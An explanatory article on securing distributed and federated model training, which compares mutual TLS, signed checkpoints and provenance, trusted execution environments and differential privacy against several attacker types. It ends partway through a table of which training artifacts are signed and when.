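# Layered defenses for distributed model training: mutual TLS, signed artifacts, trusted execution environments and differential privacy

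## How distributed training works and where it can be attacked

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on several machines that exchange intermediate results. Such a model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts step by step until the model's predictions fit a body of examples. Sometimes the work is distributed because one machine would be too slow. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Life of a Token* that a single graphics processor (GPU) would need more than three years to train a model with 1.3 billion weights on a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. In other cases, the data sits with several organizations, such as hospitals or banks, that cannot or will not share it with each other.

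Distributed training depends on network connections, shared files and other people's computers, and an attacker can target any of them. The four main defenses are mutual TLS, signed artifacts, trusted execution environments and differential privacy. They do very different jobs, which are hard to tell apart without first following the data through a training step.

### A training step inside one company

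The simplest scheme is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the examples. Each machine uses its examples to compute a gradient, a list with one number per weight. Each number gives the direction and rate at which the model's error would change if that weight rose a little. The machines then average their gradients and all apply the same correction, so the copies stay identical.

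For example, three machines might train a model with only two weights, both starting at 1.0. Machine A computes the gradient (2, −1), machine B computes (4, 3) and machine C computes (0, 1). The sum is (6, 3) and the average is (2, 1). Each machine subtracts a small fraction of that average, here a tenth, from its weights, then begins the next step with weights of (0.8, 0.9).

All-reduce is the operation that sums the machines' gradients and gives each machine the total. In the naive version, every machine sends its whole gradient to every other machine, so with *p* machines and a gradient of size *M*, each one sends (*p* − 1)*M*. Most large clusters use a method that sends less data, such as ring all-reduce. Each machine cuts its gradient into *p* chunks and passes chunks to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. A second lap distributes the finished sums. Each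 machine sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*, which stays below 2*M* however many machines join. Avesani and colleagues work with eight GPUs and a small language model with a 256 MB gradient. By their formulas, each GPU would send about 1.8 GB per step with the naive method and 448 MB with the ring.

The ring does not protect privacy, even though most of its traffic consists of partial sums. If A sends 2 and B adds 4 and sends 6, anyone who sees both messages can work out B's number. Large runs also split the model between GPUs, so the network carries activations too, which are the intermediate values the model computes directly from training examples.

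### A training round in a federation

Now suppose the three machines belong to three hospitals. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a coalition of hospitals wants a diagnostic model trained on all their patient records, but privacy law restricts sharing them. Federated learning is distributed training in which each participant keeps its raw data and sends only an update, which is the gradient or weight change it computes locally. A server, called the coordinator, collects the updates and returns the combined model.

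The standard method is federated averaging, from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The coordinator sends the current model to a selection of participants. Each trains it on local data for a while and sends back the result, and the coordinator takes an average in which participants with more data count for more:

*w*<sub>new</sub> = Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub> / *n*) *w*<sub>k</sub>

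Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the model participant *k* returns, *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of examples that participant holds, and *n* is the total. Say hospitals A and B hold 100 records each and hospital C holds 200. After one local step with the same gradients as before, they return (0.8, 1.1), (0.6, 0.7) and (1.0, 0.9). C's result counts double, so the new model is (0.85, 0.9).

With a single local step, averaging the models gives exactly the same result as averaging the gradients. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments by letting participants take many local steps between reports. There is no general reason why averaging whole models should work, and when they averaged two digit-recognition models with different random starting weights, the result was bad. When the two models shared a starting point, the average performed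 better than either model on the full training set. Participants in a federation also share a starting point, because they all begin each round from the coordinator's model.

Raw records never leave the hospital, but the gradients computed from them can reveal information about them. McMahan and colleagues point out that if a model treats text as a plain count of words, the non-zero entries in a user's gradient show exactly which words that user typed. In *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues write that participants must trust the coordinator to deliver safe code, admit only trustworthy participants, follow the aggregation procedure and use the model only for agreed purposes. The coordinator's owner must trust participants to supply good data and not to tamper with the training procedure or leak the model.

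### What an attacker can reach

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 machines with 504 GPUs, on which the Korean company Upstage trained a language model with 102 billion weights.

Training data starts on shared storage. When a session begins, each machine loads about 200 GB of data and saved model state into ordinary system memory, then reads the data from there. Encrypting the disks would therefore not protect the data once it is in memory.

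Most of the code used in a training run comes from third parties. The cluster ran a ready-made container image (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run), NVIDIA's communication library and a development build of PyTorch, a widely used training framework. Anyone who can change any of this code can make the training run do anything, including copy out the data.

Updates travel over their own network, separate from the storage and management networks. Lablup gives performance as the reason for the separation, but it also matters for security. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy* for version 2.6.0, PyTorch's distributed features send messages unencrypted, include no authorization and accept connections from anywhere. Anyone with access to the network can run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user who started the training. Unless engineers add other safeguards, restricting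 access to the network is the only protection.

During training, the weights sit in GPU memory with the gradients and activations. They are also saved in checkpoints, which are copies of the training state from which a run can restart. Restarts are routine. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained its largest Llama 3 model. A checkpoint also contains random seeds, configuration and optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026), in *DataStates-LLM*, measured 13 GB of weights and 82 GB of optimizer state in a checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights. Storage use on Lablup's cluster grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, mainly because checkpoints accumulated. For most of that period, the cluster wrote one roughly every 2 hours and 13 minutes.

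Checkpoints saved during training leave many nearly finished models on a shared disk. A thief who copies one late in the run gets most of the benefit of the training. Tampering may be worse, since a checkpoint in an unsafe format can contain code that runs when a machine loads it. PyTorch's developers tell users never to load an untrusted checkpoint in a way that allows this.

The last asset is the released model, which owners deliberately share with outsiders more often than any other asset. The same PyTorch policy warns that people can potentially recover training data from the weights.

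### Who the attackers are

Allen and colleagues write that a single organization training on data it trusts generally has no immediate privacy or integrity concerns, and that the hard problems begin when several parties contribute. This seems right for a company that owns its building, network and disks, but it understates the risk for many others. For example, five organizations ran the Lablup cluster together, including a telecom company that handled cloud operations and a storage vendor, and only one of the five was developing the model.

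Seven attackers cover most of the ground:

- A network eavesdropper copies traffic between machines. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a 2026 survey, rates this as less complex than a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker sits between the two ends and can alter updates as well.
- An impostor machine joins under a false identity, as a participant or as the coordinator. One attacker can also pose as many participants at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.
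- A cloud operator administers the machines on which the training runs, and with ordinary administrator powers can read their memory and disks.
- A curious coordinator follows the procedure faithfully, but its owner studies everything that comes in. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, use the standard term, "honest-but-curious".
- A dishonest participant is a genuine member that submits harmful data or updates, which is known as poisoning.
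- A supplier of tampered files gets a doctored image, library, dataset or checkpoint into the run.
- A person who only queries the finished model has no access to the training at all, and tries to work out from the answers what was in the data.

In the toy example, one dishonest machine can reverse the whole company cluster's update. If machine C sends (−12, −5) instead of its true gradient (0, 1), the average changes from (2, 1) to (−2, −1), and all three machines take a step in exactly the wrong direction.

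### Four defenses and what each one covers

Mutual TLS is an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity with certificates. It keeps outsiders from reading or altering updates in transit and lets the coordinator reject machines it does not recognize.

An artifact is any file that the training run uses or produces. A signature is a cryptographic mark on the file that only the holder of a secret key can make. Anyone can check it to see who signed the file and whether the file has changed since.

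A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. It can also issue an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software it loaded, which a remote party can check before sending data.

Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one record or one person's data can change the distribution of a computation's output. Training usually achieves it by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to the sum.

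GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls*, a government guide to federated learning, pairs each risk with practical controls, such as mutual TLS for outside network attackers and signed containers for supply-chain compromise. Comparing every defense with every attacker shows that protection is less even than these pairings suggest.

| Attacker | Mutual TLS | Signed artifacts | TEE | Differential privacy |
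|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Yes | No | No: data needs separate encryption once it leaves | Partly, if the sender adds the noise |
| Impostor machine | Yes, unless it holds a stolen key | No | Partly: attestation identifies software, not its owner | No |
| Cloud operator | No | Partly: exposes altered files, hides nothing | Yes | No |
| Curious coordinator | No | No | Yes, if it runs in a TEE that participants check | Partly, if participants add the noise |
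| Dishonest participant | No: it only identifies the sender | No | Partly: it can fix the code, not the quality of the data | Partly, if the coordinator caps each update |
| Supplier of tampered files | No | Yes, for changes after signing | Partly: attestation can expose changed code | No |
| Person who queries the model | No | No | No | Yes, for what answers reveal about one record |

No defense in the table has a "yes" against every attacker, and none has a "yes" against the dishonest participant. A hospital with a valid certificate, correctly signed files and a genuine TEE can still train on mislabeled records. Against this attacker, GovTech Singapore suggests monitoring the statistics of incoming updates, considering aggregation rules that resist outliers, and agreeing in advance on who may contribute what. Most of these measures fall outside the four defenses. Against the curious coordinator,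 it recommends secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates but no single update, and notes that this does not prevent poisoning or leaks from the final model.

### Protecting the computation and limiting its output

The bottom row of the table is different in kind from the others because the leak comes from the total itself, not from a breach. Suppose that A, B and C add up their gradients with a flawless TEE, connections and code signing, and that only the total, (6, 3), is released. If B and C work together and subtract their own gradients, (4, 3) and (0, 1), from the total, they get A's exact gradient, (2, −1).

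*Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, part of a series that the US standards agency NIST wrote with the UK government, distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means that an adversary learns nothing about what goes into the computation, here the updates. Output privacy means that the adversary learns nothing about the training data from the trained model. Output privacy can only be partial, because a model that revealed nothing about its data would have learned nothing from it. Of the four defenses, mutual TLS and TEEs help protect input privacy, and only differential privacy limits what the output reveals. Signatures protect the integrity of files but provide neither kind of privacy.

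With noise added, the TEE might release (6.9, 1.8) instead of (6, 3). B and C would then subtract their own gradients and get (2.9, −2.2), a noisy version of A's gradient whose accuracy depends on how much noise was added. But the noise doesn't protect against a cloud operator who can read A's memory before the gradients are summed. This is why NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* tells builders to combine both kinds of technique.

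Who adds the noise also matters. If the coordinator adds it after summing, the model that people query includes noise, but the coordinator has already seen the exact updates. NIST describes an alternative in which each participant adds a little noise before sending its update, and the combined noise protects the model even from a malicious coordinator. Daly and colleagues note that each participant's noise is typically too small to give meaningful protection on its own, so the individual updates must still be hidden until they are summed.

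## What mutual TLS guarantees about a connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, encrypts the connection between a client, which opens it, and a server, which accepts it. On the web, usually only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS the client does too. In a federation, the participants are the clients and the coordinator is the server.

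The current version of TLS is 1.3. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets three goals for it: each end can authenticate the other, only the two ends can read the data, and nobody can change the data without detection. All three should hold even against an attacker who completely controls the network.

### The handshake, message by message

Each end of the connection has a long-term private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It also has a certificate, a file that ties the public key to a name such as hospital-a. An organization called a certificate authority signs the certificate, and anyone with the authority's own certificate can check the signature.

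Hospital A's machine opens the connection with a ClientHello message. The message contains a fresh random number, the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, and a key share, which is a public value computed from a secret generated for this connection. The coordinator replies with a ServerHello containing its choice of cipher and its own key share. Both ends can now compute the same number by combining their own secret with the other's key share.

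A toy version of this exchange, called Diffie–Hellman, uses powers of 5 and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The hospital picks the secret 3, computes 5³ = 125, and sends the remainder, 10. The coordinator picks the secret 7, computes 5⁷, and sends the remainder, 17. The hospital then computes 17³ and the coordinator computes 10⁷, and both get the remainder 14. An eavesdropper sees 10 and 17 but neither secret. With numbers this small, anyone can find the secrets by trial. With the sizes that TLS uses, no known method on an ordinary computer is fast enough to find them.

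Both ends encrypt everything after this point, so the eavesdropper can't read it. The hospital can't yet rule out an impostor, because it doesn't know whose key share it received.

The coordinator then sends several encrypted messages. One is a CertificateRequest, which makes the connection mutual because the client sends no certificate without it. The coordinator next sends its Certificate and a CertificateVerify, a signature made with the coordinator's private key over all the handshake messages so far.

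Signing the whole conversation defeats a man in the middle. Suppose an attacker replaces each side's key share with its own, so that it has one shared secret with the hospital and another with the coordinator. It can forward the coordinator's genuine certificate, which is public. But the coordinator signed a conversation containing the attacker's key share instead of the hospital's, so the signature doesn't match the conversation the hospital saw. The attacker can't make a new signature without the coordinator's private key.

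The coordinator's last handshake message is Finished, which contains a checksum of the handshake that only someone with the shared secret can compute. It confirms that both ends have the same keys and the same record of the messages. If an attacker had deleted the stronger ciphers from the hospital's opening list, for example, the check would fail.

The hospital answers with its own Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished messages, and the coordinator makes the same checks on them. These checks keep an impostor from joining as a participant. Rescorla notes that a server may send data before the client's messages arrive, while the client is still unauthenticated. A coordinator should therefore hold back the model until it has checked the hospital's signature.

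Both ends then derive session keys from the shared secret and the handshake messages, with a separate key for each direction. They split the data into records and protect each one with authenticated encryption, so decryption fails if anyone changes even one bit of an update in transit.

Once both ends have deleted the temporary secrets behind their key shares, a thief who steals the hospital's long-term key can impersonate the hospital in new connections but can't decrypt recorded ones. Cryptographers call this protection of recorded connections forward secrecy. The July 2026 revision of the standard strengthens it by forbidding the reuse of a key share in another connection.

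TLS 1.3 also has a faster mode, 0-RTT, in which a returning client sends data with its first message. A federation should avoid it for updates. Rescorla warns that TLS doesn't guarantee that this data can't be replayed across connections. An attacker could record a hospital's encrypted update and send it again, and a coordinator that didn't check for duplicates would count it twice.

### What the security proofs establish

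*A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* (Dowling, Fischlin, Günther and Stebila, 2021) gives the best-known proof for the handshake and defines security as a game. The attacker controls the network, can run any number of handshakes, can learn the keys of other sessions, and can steal long-term keys after the target session ends. It then receives either the target's session key or a random string, and must tell which it was given.

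The proof is a reduction. Any attacker that wins the game noticeably more often than by guessing could be used to break one of the handshake's building blocks, by forging a signature, finding two inputs with the same hash, predicting the output of the key-derivation function, or solving a variant of the Diffie–Hellman problem. If all of these are hard, the handshake meets the game's definition of security.

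Other researchers have used software to search for logical flaws, assuming the cryptography is perfect and checking how an attacker could combine and reorder messages. Their most interesting results concern client authentication, which mutual TLS adds. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, cites two of their warnings in its references for TLS 1.3. In 2015, Cremers, Horvat, van der Merwe and Scott reported that an attacker might be able to pose as the client under a draft that allowed client certificates in resumed sessions. In the final design, the client signs a transcript that includes the server's Finished message, which ties the signature to one connection.

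The other warning, from February 2017, concerns servers that request a client certificate after the handshake. The client and server can disagree about whether the client has authenticated, because TLS has no message for the server to confirm that it accepted the certificate. A participant that must know whether it has authenticated needs explicit confirmation from the coordinator's application.

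These proofs assume that private keys stay secret, that random numbers are unpredictable and that the certificate authority signs only genuine requests. They cover the protocol's design but not mistakes in the code that implements it. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, for example, let attackers read the memory of servers that used OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, without breaking any cryptography.

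A large enough quantum computer would break the Diffie–Hellman assumption. An attacker could record traffic today and decrypt it then, which is a concern for updates computed from medical records. The replacement is a key-encapsulation mechanism, in which one end encrypts a random secret with the other's public key. NIST standardized one, ML-KEM, in August 2024, and Rescorla's revision broadens the wording on key exchange to allow such mechanisms but leaves the details to extensions. Deployments usually combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange, so that an attacker must break both. OpenSSL has offered this hybrid by default since version 3.5, released in April 2025, but both ends must support it, so a federation should check what its own connections negotiate. Most certificates still rely on older signatures, which are less urgent to replace because forging one is only useful at the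 time of the connection.

### Enrolling participants

The proofs assume the certificate authority is honest, so a federation's security depends heavily on how hospitals get their certificates. Most federations run their own authority. One practical reason is that public authorities are due to stop issuing certificates suitable for mutual TLS from 2026, as the healthcare data company RosettaHealth tells its customers.

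NVIDIA FLARE's *Distributed Provisioning* describes enrollment in an open-source federated learning framework, using a hospital federation as its example. The hospital's administrator runs a command that creates a private key and a request file on the machine that will join. The key stays on that machine, and the request file goes to the project administrator, who signs the request and returns a package with the hospital's new certificate, the authority's root certificate and the coordinator's address.

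The project administrator also sends the root certificate's fingerprint, a short hash of the file, through a separate trusted channel, and the hospital checks it against the package. Without this check, someone who intercepted the exchange could substitute their own certificate authority and later impersonate the coordinator. However, the hospital can skip the check by leaving out one option in the software.

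Another open-source framework, OpenFL, guards against a different substitution, in which the person who signs certificates certifies an impostor's key under a participant's name. OpenFL's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)* describes a manual process in which the signer phones the participant, who reads out a hash of the certificate request. A federation would do well to make both checks, since each catches a substitution that the other misses.

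Who generates the private key also matters. NVIDIA FLARE describes a centralized process in which the project administrator creates a startup kit for each participant with the private key already inside. This is simpler, but whoever made or delivered the kit could have kept a copy of the key and used it to impersonate the participant.

GovTech Singapore recommends one certificate for each participant's machine. If two hospitals shared a certificate, the coordinator couldn't cut off one hospital without the other or tell them apart in its logs. The coordinator must also compare the name in the certificate with the name the participant claims. Otherwise, hospital B could log in with its own valid certificate and submit updates as hospital A. FLARE makes this comparison on connections where its communication software exposes the name. On other connections, it relies on the check at the other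 end and on separate authentication of each message.

### Expiry, revocation and logs

A stolen key works until its certificate expires or the coordinator stops accepting it. Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage but require more frequent renewal, and a certificate that expires during a long training run can lock a hospital out.

The frameworks' certificates last about a year or longer by default. OpenFL's last one year. NVIDIA FLARE's *Cert Command* gives a default of 1,095 days for a participant and 3,650 days for the root, while FLARE's centralized process uses 360 days. To enroll through OpenFL's automated process, a participant proves its right to a certificate with a token that expires after 24 hours.

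Revocation means withdrawing a certificate before it expires, for example when a hospital leaves the project. FLARE's certificate command has three subcommands, which create a certificate authority, request a certificate and approve a request, but it has none for revocation. A project administrator who relies on that tool alone would have to issue short-lived certificates, block the participant another way, or start a new authority and enroll everyone again.

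Flower, a third open-source framework, makes revocation simple but doesn't use client certificates. According to Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes*, the coordinator keeps a list of registered public keys. Each participant connects over TLS that authenticates only the server, then signs the current time with its private key. An administrator can remove a participant with one command, after which the participant needs a new key pair to return. This is a reasonable substitute for mutual TLS, but the signature covers a timestamp rather than the handshake, so it doesn't tie the participant's identity to the session keys.

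Administrators need to check the default settings. Flower's automatic mode verifies signatures but lets any participant connect, and the list of approved keys takes effect only when an administrator turns it on. NVIDIA FLARE's *Communication Security* gives mutual TLS as the default, but the project profile for distributed enrollment defaults to one-way TLS. In the hospital example, a line in the coordinator's definition file overrides the profile and turns on mutual TLS. Without that line, the coordinator doesn't request client certificates during the handshake, although FLARE still authenticates participants when they log in.

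Many organizations also place a proxy, an intermediary server, in front of the coordinator. For mutual TLS, FLARE requires the proxy to pass encrypted traffic through untouched. If the proxy decrypts the traffic, it can read every update, and the coordinator relies on it to identify the sender. In GovTech Singapore's example, the proxy checks the certificate and passes the result to the application, which then checks a shared secret so that someone who bypasses the proxy can't simply claim to be a hospital.

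Certificates also help investigators find out later who did what. GovTech Singapore advises logging who took part in a training run, when each round started and ended, and which configuration it used. If a harmful update turns up, investigators can use the log to trace it to a certificate and then to the organization that received it. They can't tell from the log whether that organization's staff or a thief used the certificate's private key.

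### Why fast cluster traffic often runs outside TLS

TLS works well for federated training, where organizations exchange updates once per round. Machines in a single cluster exchange gradients at every training step, and the common tools don't encrypt that traffic. PyTorch's developers left encryption out for performance reasons, and they intend its distributed features for internal communication only. The *Security disclosure* for XGBoost, a library for training decision-tree models, also cites performance as the reason for ruling out TLS in all-reduce.

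The problem is partly that TLS needs an ordered stream of bytes, which software normally encrypts on the machine's main processor, while fast clusters are built to bypass that processor. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), network cards copy data directly between the memories of two machines. NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs, doesn't use the ordinary network at all. Ordinary TLS would send all this data back through the main processor.

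NCCL, the NVIDIA library that carries most GPU-to-GPU traffic, now has a partial solution. NVIDIA's *Setup* explains that NCCL does not encrypt by default, but users can build a version that runs TLS 1.3 over its TCP connections. Every process in the job uses the same secret key of at least 32 bytes. If encryption can't start, NCCL reports an error instead of continuing unencrypted.

This option doesn't cover RDMA or NVLink, so on the fastest clusters it protects the setup messages but not the gradients. It also provides weaker identification than certificates do, because knowing the shared key proves that a machine belongs to the job, but not which machine it is.

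Most operators rely on an isolated network instead of mutual TLS. Isolation keeps outsiders out without slowing training, but it doesn't encrypt traffic, so anyone who breaks into a machine on the network or administers its switches could read the gradients.

IPsec is a standard that lets two machines authenticate each other and encrypt the internet packets they exchange. It works below the training software, so PyTorch needs no changes. It identifies machines rather than programs, so malware on an approved machine can use the connection too. When the operating system does the encrypting, IPsec doesn't protect RDMA traffic, which bypasses the operating system.

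Some network cards can encrypt data themselves, which solves this for RDMA over Ethernet. The data is still unencrypted between the machine's memory and the card, so this protects against someone tapping the cable but not someone who controls the machine. A related standard, MACsec, encrypts only one link at a time. Each switch along the way decrypts the data and encrypts it again, so every switch must be trusted.

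None of these methods encrypts NVLink traffic, which the GPUs must encrypt themselves. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performance NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell GPUs have hardware to encrypt this traffic at close to full speed. The protected multi-GPU mode on the earlier Hopper generation does not encrypt it. Software support for Blackwell's encryption came after the hardware, and one user in the thread eventually reported a working system with eight Blackwell GPUs.

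### What happens when the network is not isolated

Isolation fails if someone connects a machine to the internet by mistake. This has happened often with Ray, an open-source framework for running AI workloads on many machines. Its job-submission service ran programs from anyone who could reach it, without requiring credentials. Ray's developers dispute that this behavior, listed as CVE-2023-48022, is a flaw, because they designed Ray for trusted networks.

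Attackers were exploiting the Ray vulnerability by March 2024. Lumelsky, Elbaz and their colleagues at the security company Oligo found a second campaign in early November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the attackers took over computing clusters and used them to spread the attack to others. The researchers counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. The count includes servers that attackers could reach but did not necessarily take over.

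Mutual TLS on the job-submission service would have rejected these strangers during the handshake, before they could submit anything, and a firewall would also have blocked them. The exposure grew even though the fault had been known for two years, which suggests that a warning to use a trusted network is a poor substitute for a check in the software.

PyTorch has had a similar dispute. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* includes both a report that attackers could run code through a distributed feature in versions up to 2.4.1 and the objection that PyTorch is meant to work this way. Both positions can be right, because a cluster has to run code that arrives over the network, but doing so is dangerous if it doesn't check who sent the code.

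### What the two ends can still see and do

Even when it works correctly, TLS doesn't hide who is communicating or when, and it hides the length of the data only if the endpoints add padding. Someone watching the coordinator's network could see which hospitals took part in a round and estimate the size of the model. An attacker who controls the network can also block a hospital's messages. The hospital and the coordinator would detect the broken connection, but TLS couldn't get the update through.

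TLS protects the update only until the coordinator decrypts it. When hospital A returns the model (0.8, 1.1), the coordinator's software can read those numbers, and so can an administrator with access to the machine's memory. The certificate identifies whoever holds the private key, but not the software running on the machine. Attested TLS uses a trusted execution environment to add that information.

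Nor does TLS judge what an authenticated participant sends. If hospital C submits a harmful update, the connection delivers it to the coordinator intact.

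## What a signature on code, data or a model guarantees

TLS protects a file while it crosses the network, but a checkpoint may then sit on a shared disk for weeks before anyone loads it. A digital signature stays with the file, so a machine can still verify the signature after the file has passed through untrusted storage.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit.

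A hash function is secure if it is impractical to find two files with the same hash or a file that produces a given hash (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025, *Sentry*). An attacker therefore can't practically alter a checkpoint without changing its hash.

A hash, like the root certificate's fingerprint, is only useful if it comes from somewhere the attacker can't reach. Many software teams record the hash of each package they install, which guards against later changes. But Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a recorded hash can't show that the package was the right one in the first place.

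A signature ties the hash to a key. In a toy version of RSA, a signature scheme, the signer's private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the signer computes 4⁷ and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by computing 16³ and dividing by 33, which leaves 4, the file's hash. If the file changes and its hash becomes 5, the numbers no longer match, and an attacker needs the private key to make a new signature. The private key is easy to work out in this example because 33 is 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long to prevent this.

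### Signing a checkpoint step by step

A model usually consists of several files. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could pair this week's weights with last week's configuration, and both signatures would still be valid. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format published for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, prevents this by using one signature for the whole collection. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format.

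Suppose the hospitals' coordinator saves a checkpoint as three files, one each for the weights, the optimizer state and the configuration. The signing program first hashes each file, and can split a very large file into pieces to hash them in parallel. It then lists every file name with its hash in a manifest, in a standard order so that the same files always give the same manifest.

Next, the program writes the manifest as a statement in the in-toto format, a standard for claims about files. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software that implements OMS, the statement contains the list of files and hashes and a label identifying the claim as a model signature.

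The program signs the statement with the private key and puts the statement and its signature in a small wrapper called an envelope. It then saves the envelope, with the certificate or other material needed to check the signature, in a separate file beside the checkpoint, so the three original files are unchanged.

To verify the checkpoint, a hospital's software checks the signature on the statement, then hashes the three files again and compares the results with the manifest. The example below uses invented, shortened hashes to show what happens if someone has changed one byte of the weights.

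| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash computed again |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 7d1f… | c094… |
| optimizer.safetensors | 52ae… | 52ae… |
| config.json | e83b… | e83b… |

Verification fails. The comparison shows which file changed, but not which byte, or whether the cause was an attack or a faulty disk. If the attacker also writes c094… into the manifest, the manifest no longer matches its signature. If the attacker signs the new manifest with a different key, the signature is valid but belongs to the wrong signer. The hospital must specify whose signature it expects, because a check that accepts any valid signature would also accept the attacker's.

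An added script could be dangerous even if the original files are intact. IBM tells users verifying its Granite language models to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any files.

### Three ways to hold the key

In the simplest arrangement, the coordinator's owner creates a key pair, keeps the private key and gives each hospital the public key. This works for a small federation, but if the private key leaks, the owner has to tell every hospital to stop trusting the key pair.

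An organization can instead use the kind of certificates mutual TLS relies on. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes how the company signs models with its own private key and publishes a certificate for checking them. The signing software also supports hardware tokens, which can sign without revealing the private key to the computer.

Sigstore, an open-source system, lets developers and automated training jobs sign models without long-lived keys. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. The signing program creates a new key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to that login. The program signs the model and deletes the private key. To verify the model, a hospital specifies the signer's email address or job name and the login provider, instead of a public key.

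The certificate lasts about 10 minutes, so it has nearly always expired by the time anyone checks the signature. The verifier needs evidence that the signature was made during those 10 minutes, which can be a trusted timestamp or an entry in Sigstore's public log.

*No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software security company Chainguard on December 3, 2026, describes a flaw in Sigstore, which accepted a malformed public key for which one fixed signature is valid for every message. An attacker who stole a single login token could get a certificate for that key and a timestamp for that signature, then attach both to new files indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Anyone who verifies Sigstore signatures needs the updated software.

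Without a long-lived key to steal, attackers have more reason to target the login. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, lets projects publish through a similar link to a GitHub account. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that anyone could publish to more than 1,500 packages by claiming the names of abandoned GitHub repositories. GitHub says it has fixed the problem.

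### What the public log adds and discloses

Operators of Sigstore's append-only log can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without detection. The log stores the signature and certificate from each signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model under the company's name. If verifiers require a log entry, the insider can't produce an acceptable signature without leaving a public record of it.

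A company can use the log to discover that a thief has signed a model in its name, but the log doesn't prevent the signing. The company will notice only if someone checks the log, so Sigstore's developers advise signers to monitor it for their own identity.

Some critics object that everyone depends on one central log. On the oss-security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) agreed that the log is central but didn't consider this a major problem, because independent monitors and witnesses watch it. Witnesses make it hard for the operator to show different versions of the log to different people, but they can't keep the service running if the log goes offline.

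The log doesn't contain the model, but each entry permanently discloses who signed something and when. The hospitals' entries could reveal an employee's email address, the name of a confidential project and how often that project produces checkpoints. To avoid this, a federation can run a private Sigstore service or use ordinary certificates. Outsiders can't watch a private log, so the hospitals should monitor it themselves.

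### How a file was made

Integrity means that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but an intact file can still come from a bad process. Provenance is a signed record of how the file was made and from what inputs. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats integrity and provenance as separate claims and adds a third kind for properties such as a test score.

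SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for securing software builds. Its provenance record identifies the source repository, the exact version of the code and the automated job that built the file (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). Checking this record catches attacks that a plain signature can miss. If a package registry signs whatever its users upload, a release uploaded with a stolen password gets a valid signature, just as a genuine one would. Requiring provenance can block that release because it didn't come from the project's normal build job.

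A provenance record for the hospitals' checkpoint would list the hashes of the container image, the configuration and the previous checkpoint, plus each hospital's signed statement about its dataset. If hospital C later discovers that someone tampered with its data, the others can find every checkpoint that depends on that data.

Provenance is still a claim by whoever signs it. The best check is to repeat the process and compare the results, but *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) notes that randomness and hardware differences make this difficult for training.

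Even converting a finished model can be hard to repeat. Many people run quantized models, which store each weight with fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller computer. Often a third party makes the quantized version, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. None included enough information for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly.

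Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. After they worked out two missing details (a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model), seven matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. This suggests that the gap comes mostly from incomplete records. A signature from the third party wouldn't close it, because a dishonest converter can also sign a backdoored file.

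### Where a training run signs and checks files

| Artifact | Who signs it | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | The team that builds it | Before a machine starts it |
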